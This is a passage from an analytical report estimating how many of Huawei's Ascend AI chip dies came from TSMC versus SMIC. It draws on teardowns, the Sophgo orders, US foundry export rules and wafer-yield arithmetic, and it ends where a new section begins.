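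American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) was more sceptical about Chinese 5 nm production. It reported rumours that any real 5 nm chips were coming from TSMC through third parties, and said that as of early 2026 there were no clear teardowns of a commercial 5 nm part from SMIC. Much of this disagreement is about the label, because some of the trade press calls N+3 a 5 nm process, while TechInsights and Ahmad and Wagner put it in the 7 nm class. If it does belong in the 7 nm class, American Affairs could be correct that nobody had found a true 5 nm part from SMIC. But the TSMC rumour doesn't fit the Kirin 9030, whose measurements match the next step in SMIC's own series.

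### How opinion moved

The first TSMC die found in a 910B showed that SMIC hadn't made all 910B dies, but not what share TSMC had made. Opinion on that share changed sharply within six months.

Days after the finding, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) argued in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that TSMC's supply was "relatively low volume" compared with domestic production. They said Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers through Sophgo, Bitmain and other Chinese designers, while SMIC had produced tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend's main die.

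In April 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips used TSMC dies. In the firm's later article on Huawei's production, Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC had struggled to start production and that TSMC dies filled the gap. They put Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, counting chips with dies from either foundry.

Estimates of Huawei's purchases probably did more than teardowns to change analysts' views of where its dies were made, since analysts came to believe it had obtained millions of dies from TSMC. Comparing wafer counts was also misleading because SMIC's yields on large dies were poor, according to Patel and colleagues. If, for illustration, four in five TSMC dies worked but only one in five SMIC dies did, one TSMC wafer would supply as many working dies as four from SMIC. Tens of thousands of SMIC wafers could then have produced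 far fewer chips than one would expect from the wafer count.

Parts of the trade press didn't fully reflect the change. Notebookcheck's October 2025 article on the TSMC dies in the 910C still said that Huawei "is producing it at SMIC". It also described all 653,000 of the 910Cs expected in 2025 as using TSMC dies, although SemiAnalysis had included chips with SMIC dies in that number. The article therefore overstated both foundries' roles. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* accepted that Huawei had stockpiled dies but said the think-tank account behind the story contained several inaccuracies.

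### What a few samples can prove

Even a perfect teardown identifies the foundry of only one chip. Suppose SMIC made a share s of all 910Cs and a laboratory picks n of them at random. The probability that every one has TSMC dies is (1 − s)ⁿ. The highest SMIC share that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

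| Chips examined, all with TSMC dies | SMIC's share could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If every chip in a random sample has a TSMC die, five chips are enough to rule out an SMIC majority with 95% confidence, and 29 are enough to show that SMIC made no more than a tenth. The public reports mention "at least one" 910B and "multiple" 910Cs. If "multiple" meant two, SMIC could have made up to 78% of 910Cs even if the samples were random. The public teardowns alone can't support the statement that the "vast majority" of Ascends had TSMC dies.

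A few samples can still help choose between rival estimates. Suppose one analyst thinks TSMC supplied 20% of Ascend dies and another thinks 90%. The probability that three randomly chosen chips all have TSMC dies is 0.2³ = 0.8% if the first analyst is right and 0.9³ = 73% if the second is. Finding TSMC dies in all three would therefore favour the second estimate by about 91 to 1, although it couldn't reliably distinguish 90% from 70%.

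Both calculations assume that chips are chosen at random, but teardown samples aren't. Laboratories buy what they can get, often soon after launch and perhaps several chips from one seller. If ten 910Cs came from two production batches, and each batch used dies from a single foundry, the laboratory would have only two independent observations, and the upper limit on SMIC's share would be 78% rather than 26%. Counting both logic dies in each 910C doesn't double the sample either, because Huawei may well pair dies from the same batch.

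Timing creates another bias, because Huawei was using up a fixed stock of TSMC dies while SMIC increased production. Chips from early in a production run may therefore contain more TSMC silicon than later ones. Suppliers can also vary within a single model. Ahmad and Wagner found both Samsung and CXMT memory in the 16 GB version of the Kirin 9030, so someone who opened only one unit might have reported a single supplier.

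A better study would sample chips from several data centres, record their package dates, and calculate SMIC's share separately for each period. It would need owners willing to let dozens of expensive chips be destroyed. For now, the share has to come mainly from estimates of how many dies each foundry supplied, with teardowns as a check.

### Restrictions on TechInsights and the open question of the Ascend 950

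On 9 October 2025, six days after Bloomberg's report on the 910C, China added TechInsights to its Unreliable Entity List, which made samples harder to get. The measure bars the firm from doing business with organisations or individuals in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). Global Trade Alert's *China* entry shows that it also covers nine subsidiaries and gives no end date.

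China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused TechInsights and the other companies listed that day, as a group, of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It didn't mention Huawei. American Affairs attributes the listing to TechInsights' reporting on Huawei designs made at TSMC. That explanation fits the timing and the last accusation, but the ministry hasn't confirmed it.

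TechInsights still published its Kirin 9030 findings two months after the listing. But phones are easy to buy and carry across a border, while Ascend cards go mostly to data centres in China. The restriction is therefore likely to matter more for AI chips, and could leave laboratories with an even less representative sample of them.

TechInsights also has a new competitor. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis published Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of the Kirin 9030, the first from a laboratory it had spent 18 months building in Hillsboro, Oregon, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner say that TechInsights, a direct rival of SemiAnalysis, is up for sale and has underinvested in equipment. Either way, a second laboratory is useful because it can repeat disputed measurements. SemiAnalysis also publishes estimates of Huawei's production, which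 its teardowns could test.

As of early December 2026, no public teardown appears to have identified who makes the Ascend 950's logic dies, though Ahmad and Wagner mention future teardowns of Ascend chips. Epoch AI attributes the dies to SMIC but cites no teardown of the chip. The physical evidence it mentions is a "purported image", which it uses to infer the memory type.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) ran test programs on a 950PR to time how long each core took to read from the same series of memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups with different timing patterns, which matched the chip's two logic dies. Tests like these can reveal a chip's internal layout, but they can't measure its gate pitch or identify its foundry.

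SMIC is still the most likely maker of the 950 die. Huawei's stockpiled TSMC dies were made for the 910B and 910C. They can't be used in the 950, which has a new, smaller die design. For TSMC to have made the 950 die, Huawei would have needed another hidden order after the first was exposed. TechInsights predicts low yields for N+3, but that doesn't rule SMIC out.

A teardown still might not identify the exact factory. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong at the government's direction. Dies from the two companies could have nearly the same measurements. This wouldn't affect the foundry-based share, since both companies manufacture in mainland China, but it would make it harder to estimate SMIC's own output from teardowns.

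## Counting the dies made abroad for Chinese designers

Teardowns show that TSMC made some of the dies in Huawei's Ascend chips. To find out how many, analysts have to estimate the size of the orders. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, placed the largest known orders with TSMC, and those dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

### The Sophgo orders

*Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes a letter in which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says the exports took place in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, according to an April 2025 Reuters story in Claims Journal.

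The supply stopped in late 2024. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the first 910B teardown and alerted the Taiwanese and US governments, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or below that were suitable for AI to China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. From then on Huawei had a fixed stockpile of TSMC dies to use up, unless it had found another way to get them.

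Published counts of the stockpile differ by almost a million dies. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put it at more than 2 million in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A month later, Patel and colleagues put it at 2.9 million, and in September they wrote that Huawei had received "more than 2.9M". Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei.

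The counts don't strictly contradict each other, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. Heim's figure and the first one from Patel and colleagues appeared within eight days of each other and may share a source, so their agreement supports the higher number less than it seems to.

### Checking the counts against the money

TSMC charges by the wafer, so the value of the orders offers a rough check:

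working dies = (total spending ÷ price per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

Patel and colleagues put the spending at about $500 million. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but $10,000 is a common rough figure for a 7 nm wafer. At that price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. CSIS estimates that one wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910B, so those wafers would hold about 4 million dies, including defective ones.

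| Price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Dies before defects | Yield needed for 2.0 million | Yield needed for 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 5.0 million | 40% | 58% |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 4.0 million | 50% | 73% |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 3.3 million | 60% | 87% |

TSMC has run its 7 nm process since 2018, so a yield of 50% to 75% is believable even for a die this large. Huawei can also use some imperfect dies, since the 910B has 20 to 25 active cores. Both counts are therefore consistent with the amount paid if a wafer cost $10,000. At $12,000, the higher count looks somewhat doubtful, because a yield of 87% would be surprisingly high. A stockpile of 1 million would be harder to explain, because it would mean TSMC had a yield of only 25% or charged far more than usual.

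Both counts could also be right if the 2.9 million figure was originally a count of every die on the wafers, including defective ones. A 70% yield would then leave 2.03 million working dies, and the price would come to about $13,800 a wafer, which is high but not impossible. However, Patel and colleagues clearly treat all 2.9 million as working dies, because they convert the figure into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which takes exactly that many.

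The $500 million may have been calculated by halving a possible $1 billion fine rather than measured independently. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, and Reuters had just reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. If the number came from that report, it is a minimum for the value of the orders. If the orders were worth $600 million and each wafer cost $10,000, a yield of 60% would be enough to produce 2.9 million working dies.

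### How many Ascends the stockpile could cover

A 910B takes one die and a 910C takes two, so shipments can be converted into dies:

dies needed = (number of 910Bs + 2 × number of 910Cs) ÷ share that survive packaging

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Treating all the 2024 chips and the other 152,000 from 2025 as 910Bs gives:

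507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) = 1,965,000 dies

Some dies don't survive being joined to memory. CSIS puts the share of 910Cs that do at about 75%, and Epoch AI assumes 80%.

| Share surviving packaging | Dies needed for 2024 and 2025 | With a stockpile of 2.0 million | With a stockpile of 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.97 million | just enough | 0.93 million left over |
| 80% | 2.46 million | 0.46 million short | 0.44 million left over |
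| 75% | 2.62 million | 0.62 million short | 0.28 million left over |

If TSMC made 2.9 million dies, it could have supplied the dies for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years. If it made 2.0 million and 75% survived, it could have supplied at most 76% of the dies, and at least 0.6 million must have come from elsewhere, almost certainly SMIC.

The table's total could be too low or too high, depending on two assumptions. "Most" of the 2024 chips being 910Bs could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. If almost half were 910Cs, the two years' chips would require about 2.2 million dies without packaging losses, or 2.96 million at a 75% packaging yield, slightly more than even the larger stockpile. But the 75% yield is for the 910C, and the simpler 910B's is probably higher. If only 910Cs were lost in packaging, the total in the table's last row would fall from 2.62 million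 to 2.4 million.

The arithmetic gives a maximum for TSMC's share. It can't show that Huawei used the dies this way, because SMIC was making the same kind of die at the same time and the shipment figures include both. Every SMIC die that Huawei used in 2025 left a TSMC die in storage. Huawei may also have held back finished chips or kept some for its own use.

The minimum share of dies that TSMC must have made depends on how many SMIC could make, and Patel and colleagues' account of this is hard to follow. They expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is nearly 2.5 million dies, while all the Ascends shipped that year contained about 1.46 million. Taken literally, their forecast means SMIC could have made all of those dies without TSMC. Yet they also write that production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the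 TSMC dies, and that Huawei could have made only 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 even with unlimited memory.

TSMC probably supplied most of the 2024 chips, since SMIC was still struggling to start production. For 2025, TSMC's share could be anywhere from a modest fraction to nearly all, depending on which estimate of SMIC's output is right.

### When the stockpile ran out

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Based on their shipment figures, Huawei would have used about 1.85 million of the 2.9 million dies by the end of August 2025 if 80% survived packaging, it used only TSMC dies, and it shipped at a steady pace that year. At about 152,000 dies a month, the remaining 1.05 million would have lasted seven months, until around the end of March 2026. Any dies from SMIC would have made the supply last longer, so June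 is a reasonable outer estimate.

A stockpile of 2.0 million dies would have run out much sooner. On the same assumptions, 150,000 would have remained at the end of August 2025, enough for one month.

Epoch AI believes Huawei used much of the stockpile in 2025 and assumes in its model that Huawei uses the rest by the end of 2026. Nobody outside Huawei has reported seeing the stockpile run out.

Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. At 80% survival, these need 1.08 million dies, which brings the three-year total to about 3.5 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million would be about 0.6 million short, and one of 2.0 million would be about 1.5 million short. If the forecast is right, some 910Cs must contain SMIC dies whichever stockpile count is correct. But Epoch AI calculated the 430,000 from the foreign memory it thinks Huawei has left, so the figure is an estimate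 of how many chips that memory could support, and isn't evidence that Huawei has enough logic dies to make them.

### The investigation of TSMC

The Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo by April 2025. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. Officials had taken no public action, and it was unclear how or when the matter would end (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, Claims Journal).

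Some later accounts reported the possible fine as a real one. Eight days after the Reuters story, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". Zuhair, in *Huawei Is Still Reportedly Sourcing Chips From TSMC*, described the fine as already imposed. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", which could leave the same impression. But in a July 2026 letter to the department about the Sophgo affair, the only penalty Senator Elizabeth Warren cited was the possible one in the 2025 Reuters story (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). No fine or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

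A fine of $1 billion would be unusually large. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million over sales to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, a penalty equal to about 27% of those sales. The same proportion of $500 million would be roughly $136 million.

When the US Commerce Department believes a company has broken export rules, it usually sends the company a proposed charging letter that lists the dates and value of the transactions. If such a letter in TSMC's case becomes public, it could replace the $500 million estimate with an official figure and show how long the deliveries lasted. Those details would be more useful for counting dies than the size of the fine.

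TSMC says it complies with the law and is cooperating with the department. Heim argued that TSMC should have refused the order no matter who was behind it, because the design was plainly for AI and Sophgo is based in China.

### The due-diligence rule for foundries

The Sophgo case exposed a weakness in the controls. A foundry sees a customer's name and a design, but because it often ships bare dies, it may not know how fast the finished chip will be or who will end up with it. The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the rule as giving foundries "objective, bright-line rules" for spotting risky orders.

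The rule reverses the starting assumption. A foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip it exports is a restricted data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The customer is a chip designer with "approved" or "authorized" status, and it attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
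- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the number of transistors in the finished product.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

Transistor counts are useful because they roughly indicate how powerful a chip can be, and the company that packages the chip can check the count without relying on the customer's word. Under this rule, Sophgo could not have received bare dies just by understating what they were for.

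The foundry rule specifies which chips foundries must treat as restricted, but the licence requirement for sending those chips to most of the world came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the licence requirement the foundry rule depended on, and that a foundry could therefore again make advanced chips for an unvetted intermediary in a third country.

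Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still break US rules. That is true if the foundry recognises the front company, but the Sophgo orders show how much a foundry can supply before anyone does. Moolenaar, a Republican, shared Warren's concern about the gap and wrote to Kessler in August 2026, asking him to confirm that the foundry rule was still in effect. Moolenaar thought much of the industry already behaved as if it were. Alper, who reported on the letter for Reuters, traced the uncertainty to the same decision about the Diffusion Rule.

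BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rewrote the arrangement in November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. It also leaves designers in countries where a licence is required with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the location of the designer's ultimate parent company matters as well as the designer's own, so a Chinese company can't avoid the change by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

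The route through approved packaging companies has narrowed the most, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Foundries had used it as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. 이 says the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies abroad, and expects it to hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms.

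These changes make another order like Sophgo's less likely, but one remains possible between May 2025 and November 2026. Estimates that treat the stockpile as fixed since late 2024 assume that no such order got through.

### Other Huawei chips that may come from TSMC

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company, but said they could not verify it. By September they believed that TSMC was making two other kinds of Huawei chip through shell companies: the switches that connect Ascends to each other in large systems, and the Kunpeng 930 server processor, on TSMC's 5 nm process.

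TSMC responded to the April rumour by telling Zuhair that it "has not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020". This does little to settle the later claim, because TSMC said it months before that claim appeared. It would also be literally true of the Sophgo dies, since TSMC supplied those to Sophgo.

Little public evidence supports the claim. Even if the enthusiast who took apart a Kunpeng 930 identified the foundry correctly, the die could be stock from before the 2020 cut-off, like the processor in Huawei's Qingyun laptop. Patel and colleagues offer no teardown of the switches.

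Neither kind of chip counts towards the foundry-based share, since neither is an AI chip. But they affect it indirectly, because SMIC would otherwise have to use some of its limited advanced capacity to make them. Phone processors have the same effect. Oppo and Xiaomi can legally have theirs made at TSMC, and Patel and colleagues point out that this leaves SMIC with more room for Ascends. A ban on those orders could therefore reduce China's output of AI chips.

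### Where other Chinese designers have their chips made

Huawei accounted for about half of the 1.64 million Chinese-brand AI chips shipped in 2025. Other Chinese companies sold the remaining 830,000 or so, and the evidence about their foundries is much poorer than the evidence about Huawei's.

In practice, US controls on the use of overseas foundries cover companies on the Entity List and chips above certain performance limits, so a Chinese designer that is not on the list can still order a slower chip from TSMC. MetaX and Enflame reportedly gave TSMC weaker designs in late 2023 for this reason. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the controls more broadly, as prohibiting Chinese firms from using overseas foundries.

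Designers' own announcements are good evidence for older chips, because companies had reason to advertise a contract with TSMC or Samsung before the export controls. A share prospectus can show which suppliers a company paid, though rarely for which product, and companies can ask to leave out names they consider sensitive. An Entity List entry shows when foreign foundries lost permission to supply a company, but it doesn't prove that supply stopped. Huawei had been on the list for years when it received its TSMC dies.

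| Designer | Earlier foundry | Foundry in 2025–26 | Main evidence | Confidence (earlier; current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | TSMC | a mainland foundry, reportedly | process of its 2019 Hanguang 800; press reports in 2025 about a newer chip | high; medium |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | Samsung | unclear | joint announcement by Baidu and Samsung in 2019 | high; low |
| Cambricon | TSMC | moving to SMIC | 2020 prospectus; Entity List, 2022; Chan and colleagues; Patel and colleagues | high; medium to high |
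| Hygon | probably GlobalFoundries | unclear | its early processors used an AMD design; Entity List, 2019 | low; low |
| Moore Threads | probably TSMC | probably a mainland foundry | Entity List, 2023 | medium; low |
| Biren | TSMC | probably a mainland foundry | its own presentation of the BR100 in 2022; Entity List, 2023 | high; low |
| MetaX | TSMC | a mainland foundry for its C600 | reported redesign for TSMC; company's description of the C600 | medium; medium |
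| Enflame | GlobalFoundries, later TSMC | unclear | joint announcement with GlobalFoundries in 2019; reported redesign for TSMC | high for GlobalFoundries, medium for TSMC; low |
| Iluvatar | TSMC | TSMC | Chan and colleagues | high; medium to high |

Where the table gives a mainland foundry as probable, the reasoning is mostly legal. Biren and Moore Threads joined the Entity List in October 2023, and TSMC can't knowingly supply them without a licence, so SMIC is the obvious alternative. Both designers could also have sold chips from stock for some time after the listing.

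The date when the United States listed a chip designer may not show when its supply from TSMC ended. Cambricon's listing in December 2022 should have ended its orders there, but Chan and colleagues at Morgan Stanley date the start of its move to SMIC to 2025 and still treat its MLU590 as an import in their cost estimates. Cambricon may have stockpiled chips, an intermediary may have supplied it, or the bank's date may be wrong. Patel and colleagues also expect a shift toward SMIC, which they think will have more room for Cambricon once Huawei opens its own factories. TSMC is the safer guess for who made the chips that Cambricon sold in 2023 and 2024.

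T-Head affects the total most because it shipped 265,000 chips in 2025, far more than any of the other eight. If a mainland foundry made all of them, T-Head added more to China's own chip output that year than most of the others could have. Its contribution was smaller if some were older chips made by TSMC. The public evidence doesn't show how many came from each foundry.

Iluvatar has legal access to TSMC and is the clearest case of a Chinese AI chip designer that currently does business there. Its chips count toward the designer-based share but not the foundry-based share. Unlike Huawei's stockpile, its supply can be renewed.

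Other reports of foreign orders in 2026 are vaguer. Alper reports that Senator Jim Banks co-wrote a letter in June urging the administration to stop contract manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for the overseas units of Chinese companies. Warren cited a press report that an unknown number of high-end chips might be reaching Beijing through the gap in the foundry rule. Neither account names a chip or customer, so they are evidence that such orders were possible, but not that TSMC or Samsung filled any. If either did, the dies would come on top of the 2 to 3 million in Huawei's stockpile, and a count that assigns every new Chinese chip to SMIC would miss them.

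## Estimating what Chinese foundries can make

TSMC's dies for Huawei came from a few orders that investigators could trace. SMIC doesn't publish how many advanced wafers it makes, who gets them or how many of their dies work. Analysts therefore estimate each quantity separately and multiply:

working dies per year = wafers started per month × 12 × Huawei's share × the share of Huawei's wafers used for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield

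A *wafer start* is a blank wafer entering production, and foundries usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month. An estimate based on wafer starts gives a number of logic dies. Packaging losses and memory supply then limit how many of those dies become finished chips.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

Geometry gives a good approximation for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × d²) ÷ (4 × A) − (π × d) ÷ √(2 × A)

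The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies along the wafer's round edge. On a 300 mm wafer, a 665 mm² die gives 106.3 − 25.8, or 80 whole dies. A 400 mm² die gives 176.7 − 33.3, or 143.

The formula ignores the wafer's unusable rim and the gaps left between dies for the saw, so it slightly overestimates the number of dies per wafer. For the first Ascend 910's 456 mm² die, it gives 123 dies per wafer, while CSET counted 120. This error of a few percent is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

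### How yield falls with die size

The simplest yield formula is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

D is the *defect density*, the average number of fatal flaws per unit of area. A × D is the average number of fatal flaws per die, and Y is the probability that a die has none, if flaws fall at random.

Epoch AI applies this reasoning to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a 137 mm² die made on SMIC's N+2. It assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies:

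D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 = 0.0026 flaws per mm², or 0.26 per cm²

At that defect density, the yield would be 12% for an 800 mm² die, 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² die, and 35% for the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die. The next table converts those yields into finished chips, using two logic dies per chip and Epoch AI's 80% packaging yield.

| Per wafer | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies before defects | 80 | 143 |
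| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Finished chips | 5.7 | 20 |
| Compute | 4.5 H100e | 10.3 H100e |

A wafer therefore produces about 3.5 times as many 950s as 910Cs, which together provide 2.3 times as much compute. With no defects, the compute advantage would be only about 15%. This supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank the die mainly to improve yield.

The comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, although SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, a newer process that is harder to run. But because the 950's die is smaller, a wafer of 950s would still deliver more compute than a wafer of 910Cs unless N+3's defect density reached 1.8 times the assumed value.

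CFR draws a stronger conclusion from the 950's lower performance, suggesting that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them. Large-scale production at SMIC looks expensive, since 14 working dies per wafer is about a quarter of what TSMC would get at a 73% yield. But that doesn't show that SMIC made none, because Huawei had few alternatives and might have accepted the cost.

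### How reliable the 18% is

Epoch AI's 70% is an assumption chosen to illustrate the effect of die size, and no public measurement of the Kirin's yield supports it. Small changes in it have large effects on big dies:

| Assumed yield of the 137 mm² phone die | Implied yield at 665 mm² | Implied yield at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 23% |
| 70% | 18% | 35% |
| 80% | 34% | 52% |
| 90% | 60% | 74% |

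Two facts suggest the formula is too pessimistic about large dies. Flaws tend to cluster, so one die may have several while its neighbours have none. A common version of the formula that allows for moderate clustering turns the same 70% into 24% at 665 mm² and 39% at 400 mm². The formula also counts dies with faulty cores as scrap, but Huawei can use some of them.

The Japanese bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30% in a 2025 note on Nvidia that also discussed Ascend chips, according to the hardware site Wccftech. If that figure is for the 665 mm² die, the same process would yield about 78% on the phone die. Mizuho's estimate and Epoch AI's example would then differ by eight percentage points on a phone chip, but by a factor of 1.7 on an Ascend.

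TechInsights predicted that N+3 would yield poorly on data-centre chips, partly because of their die size. Two months later, *The $100 Billion Question* (TechInsights, 2026) argued that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. The two analyses are compatible if die size is the problem, and the 950 uses the approach that the later one recommends.

### Grunewald's estimate for 2026

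Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies China's AI chip supply, made one of the more explicit estimates in 2026. He started with 60,000 advanced wafers a month, gave Huawei 75% of them and assumed that Huawei would use half of its share for AI chips:

60,000 × 12 × 75% × 50% = 270,000 wafers a year

At 80 dies per wafer, that is 21.6 million dies before defects. With Grunewald's yield range of 35% to 65%, 7.6 million to 14 million of them would work. His median is 9.4 million working dies, which corresponds to a yield of 44% at 80 dies per wafer, or 50% at about 70.

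At an 18% yield, the same wafers produce only 3.9 million dies. After packaging losses, and with enough memory, that would make about 1.6 million 910Cs instead of 3.8 million.

Grunewald's yield range for the 665 mm² die implies that SMIC gets a yield of 81% to 92% on a phone die the size of the Kirin 9020. His disagreement with Epoch AI's example is therefore about whether SMIC loses three in ten phone dies or fewer than two in ten. People at SMIC and Huawei know the actual yield, but neither company publishes it.

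The number of dies is also a poor measure once die size changes. If SMIC used all 270,000 wafers for the 950's die at a 35% yield, it would make about 13.6 million dies. That is more dies than Grunewald's median, but slightly less compute (2.8 million H100e compared with 3.0 million). Estimates for 2026 and later should therefore specify which die they count.

### How many wafers SMIC starts

Grunewald's 60,000 matches a forecast by Patel and colleagues, who expect SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative.

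Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand*, published in early 2026, gives a much lower starting point. Two people told the newspaper that China was making fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One of them described a target of another 500,000 by 2030. Index.vn reported a lower Morgan Stanley forecast for 2030 of 50,000 wafers a month on 12 nm and below.

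Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output. A factory can have machines for 45,000 wafers a month but start only 20,000 while engineers are still adjusting a process. The sources may also define "advanced" differently. Neither explanation is documented, and the gap alone changes the final estimate by more than a factor of two.

SMIC's accounts are only indirect evidence of how many AI chips it can make. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers all its factories, most of which make older kinds of chip. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. SMIC's co-chief executive credited AI-related demand, but his examples were power, specialty memory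 and controller chips, not AI processors.

Revenue still provides a rough check on the capacity figures. At $10,000 a wafer, the price assumed earlier for TSMC, 45,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $1.35 billion a quarter, or 42% of SMIC's revenue. At 20,000 a month, the share would be 19%. The higher share is possible but high for a company with many older factories, and it would be higher still if SMIC charges more than TSMC because its process is more laborious. This is mild evidence that SMIC was running fewer than 45,000 advanced wafers a month.

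Phone sales provide a minimum estimate of how many wafers SMIC can make. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin chips*. A wafer holds about 459 dies of 137 mm², of which 321 work at a 70% yield. If SMIC made all the chips at that size, it needed about 310,000 wafers over roughly 38 months, or about 8,000 a month. The figure could be lower if some products contained smaller or stockpiled chips. The monthly rate was probably higher in 2026 than in 2023.

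Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 gives another minimum for SMIC's capacity. Epoch expects about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take 4,400 wafers a month at the yields in its example. Another 430,000 910Cs would take 6,300 a month if SMIC made all their dies, and fewer if Huawei still had TSMC dies to use. With the phone chips, the total is between 12,000 and 19,000 wafers a month. Even Nikkei's ceiling of 20,000 could cover that, with little left for other customers. Huawei's shipments therefore don't establish whether SMIC can make 20,000 wafers a month or three times as many.

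Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. With a similar delay for logic, chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If 60,000 is the rate at the end of 2026 and capacity grew steadily, the average over that period was about 46,000, so using 60,000 for the whole year overstates output by about 30%.

Some published totals are also too high for the number of wafers they assume. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, even if every one works. According to the website 3DTested, the same monthly wafer output is enough for several million chips a year. That is much closer to the 3.5 million to 5.8 million working dies a year it would supply at yields of 18% to 30%.

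JP Morgan's forecast is far below all of these, and less than a tenth of Grunewald's median. According to 3DTested, the bank expected 600,000 to 650,000 Huawei dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, converted to a standard die of 700 mm². The two estimates may be of different things, since a bank forecasting sales has reason to count only the chips that memory supplies allow, while Grunewald estimated what the foundry could make.

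### Who gets the wafers

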